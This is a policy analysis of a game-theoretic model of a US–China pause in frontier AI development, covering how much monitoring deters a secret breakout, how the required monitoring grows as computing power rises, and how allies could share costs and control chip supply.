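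Monitoring can make cheating unattractive. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitors would make if a country cheated, and w the response window, the time the other country has to act before it loses its position. If the monitors discover the cheating within that window, the other country resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. The chance of escaping discovery is e^(−mw), so complying is at least as good as cheating when:

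2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to:

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

With a 12-month window, an average of 0.032 findings a month would be enough to deter cheating. Monitors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, but the loss from discovery is large enough for that chance to be a deterrent.

The two countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will therefore pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window that allows an agreement is:

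0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later makes faster progress. The follower could therefore catch up sooner, even though it is no closer to the leader than before.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
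|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a value of 1.0. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating exceeds the value of cooperation. This date changes a lot under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
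|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Equal rivals, with a secret 12-month advance being decisive | 12.4 |
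| Follower six months behind, with equal computing power and no diffusion | They never start |

Gan assumes that matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worth paying for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until too little of the planned 36-month pause remained for a cheat to catch up.

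The rows on rivals' strength give some support to people who want the United States to stay ahead, since a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up. But the row on control counts against their view. If the follower expects to do badly in a race whose outcome favours the leader, it also expects less from a cooperative future in which the leader has the larger share, so it is more tempted to attempt a secret breakout.

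### How far to trust these dates

The general result is more believable than any of the dates. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a breakout will become faster, and monitoring that was adequate at the start may not be later. The 18.9 months come from assumed payoffs and an assumed price for monitoring. The model also treats monitoring only as an expense, so it leaves out the risk that inspectors might discover secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

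At the minimum level of monitoring the model requires, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, and governments would probably want much better odds. To catch 90% of cheats within a 12-month window, monitors would need to make 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example. An agreement that required this much monitoring could not start unless monitoring became much cheaper or the countries valued cooperation more.

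Much also depends on what the follower would gain by pulling ahead. Gan assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final capability level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the leader would have less to fear from a long pause.

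A very dangerous technology can also undermine the threat that holds the agreement together. Gan tests a scenario in which a full-speed race has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a race in response to a breakout, so its threat to do so is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger made pacing easier in their model of competing companies, but those companies did not have to threaten a response that might kill them.

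The benefits of a pause are uncertain too. In the same scenario, a 24-month joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can also remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%. Both countries therefore have a strong reason to share safety research, whichever is ahead.

Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than any of the dates in Gan's main example. The plan's threat to destroy new data centres is meant to keep a cheat's catch-up time from shrinking by limiting the cheat to the chips it had before the deal. But Plan A would also help the follower catch up before the pause began, and Gan finds that agreements between near equals need more monitoring. The plan's openness might make that monitoring cheaper, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

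### What allies could add

In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring extends a pause more than almost anything else. If allies paid half of both countries' monitoring costs, for example by supplying inspectors and equipment, cooperation could last until month 31.8 instead of 18.9. But allies might also want a say before anyone responded to a violation. If this delayed the response by two months, cooperation would last until month 25.4 if allies shared the costs, but only until month 10.9 if they didn't. Allies would therefore do best to agree in advance how to respond to a confirmed violation.

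Allies' chip companies would be even more useful than their money. No agreement could control new chips without the factories in Taiwan and South Korea and the machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Under Plan A, both the United States and China would audit chip production, so Taiwan would have to admit inspectors from China, which claims its territory. Inspectors from a third country could do the audits instead if both Washington and Beijing trusted them, but finding such a country might take a long time.

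Allies can also slow a follower by protecting models and research from theft. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of its research capacity. This suggests better security at AI companies could delay a follower more than somewhat tighter chip controls. But better security would be hard to combine with Plan A, which requires companies to publish their methods.

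Each additional member must also think the agreement is worthwhile. Scher and colleagues start with only two governments on the council because a small group can change the rules quickly. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, other countries would be observers with little real say. Allies would have to open their data centres and limit their AI projects under rules written by the United States and China. The MIRI limits would stop Canada and the European Union from training the frontier models they now want to build in case the United States cuts them off.

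Access to models and a share of the economic gains might persuade some other countries to join. Leaving them out would be risky, since Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China paused, the next-best developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Sanctions could bring in a reluctant country, but using them against an ally would damage the cooperation that inspections need.

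Governments can prepare to verify a slowdown before they agree on a treaty. IFP, the Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Harack thinks early research could lower both the cost of verification and governments' worries about security. Allies could begin by inspecting one another's data centres. American companies would still want to keep their secrets from French inspectors, so such a trial would test whether the equipment protects secrets as well as whether it catches cheating.
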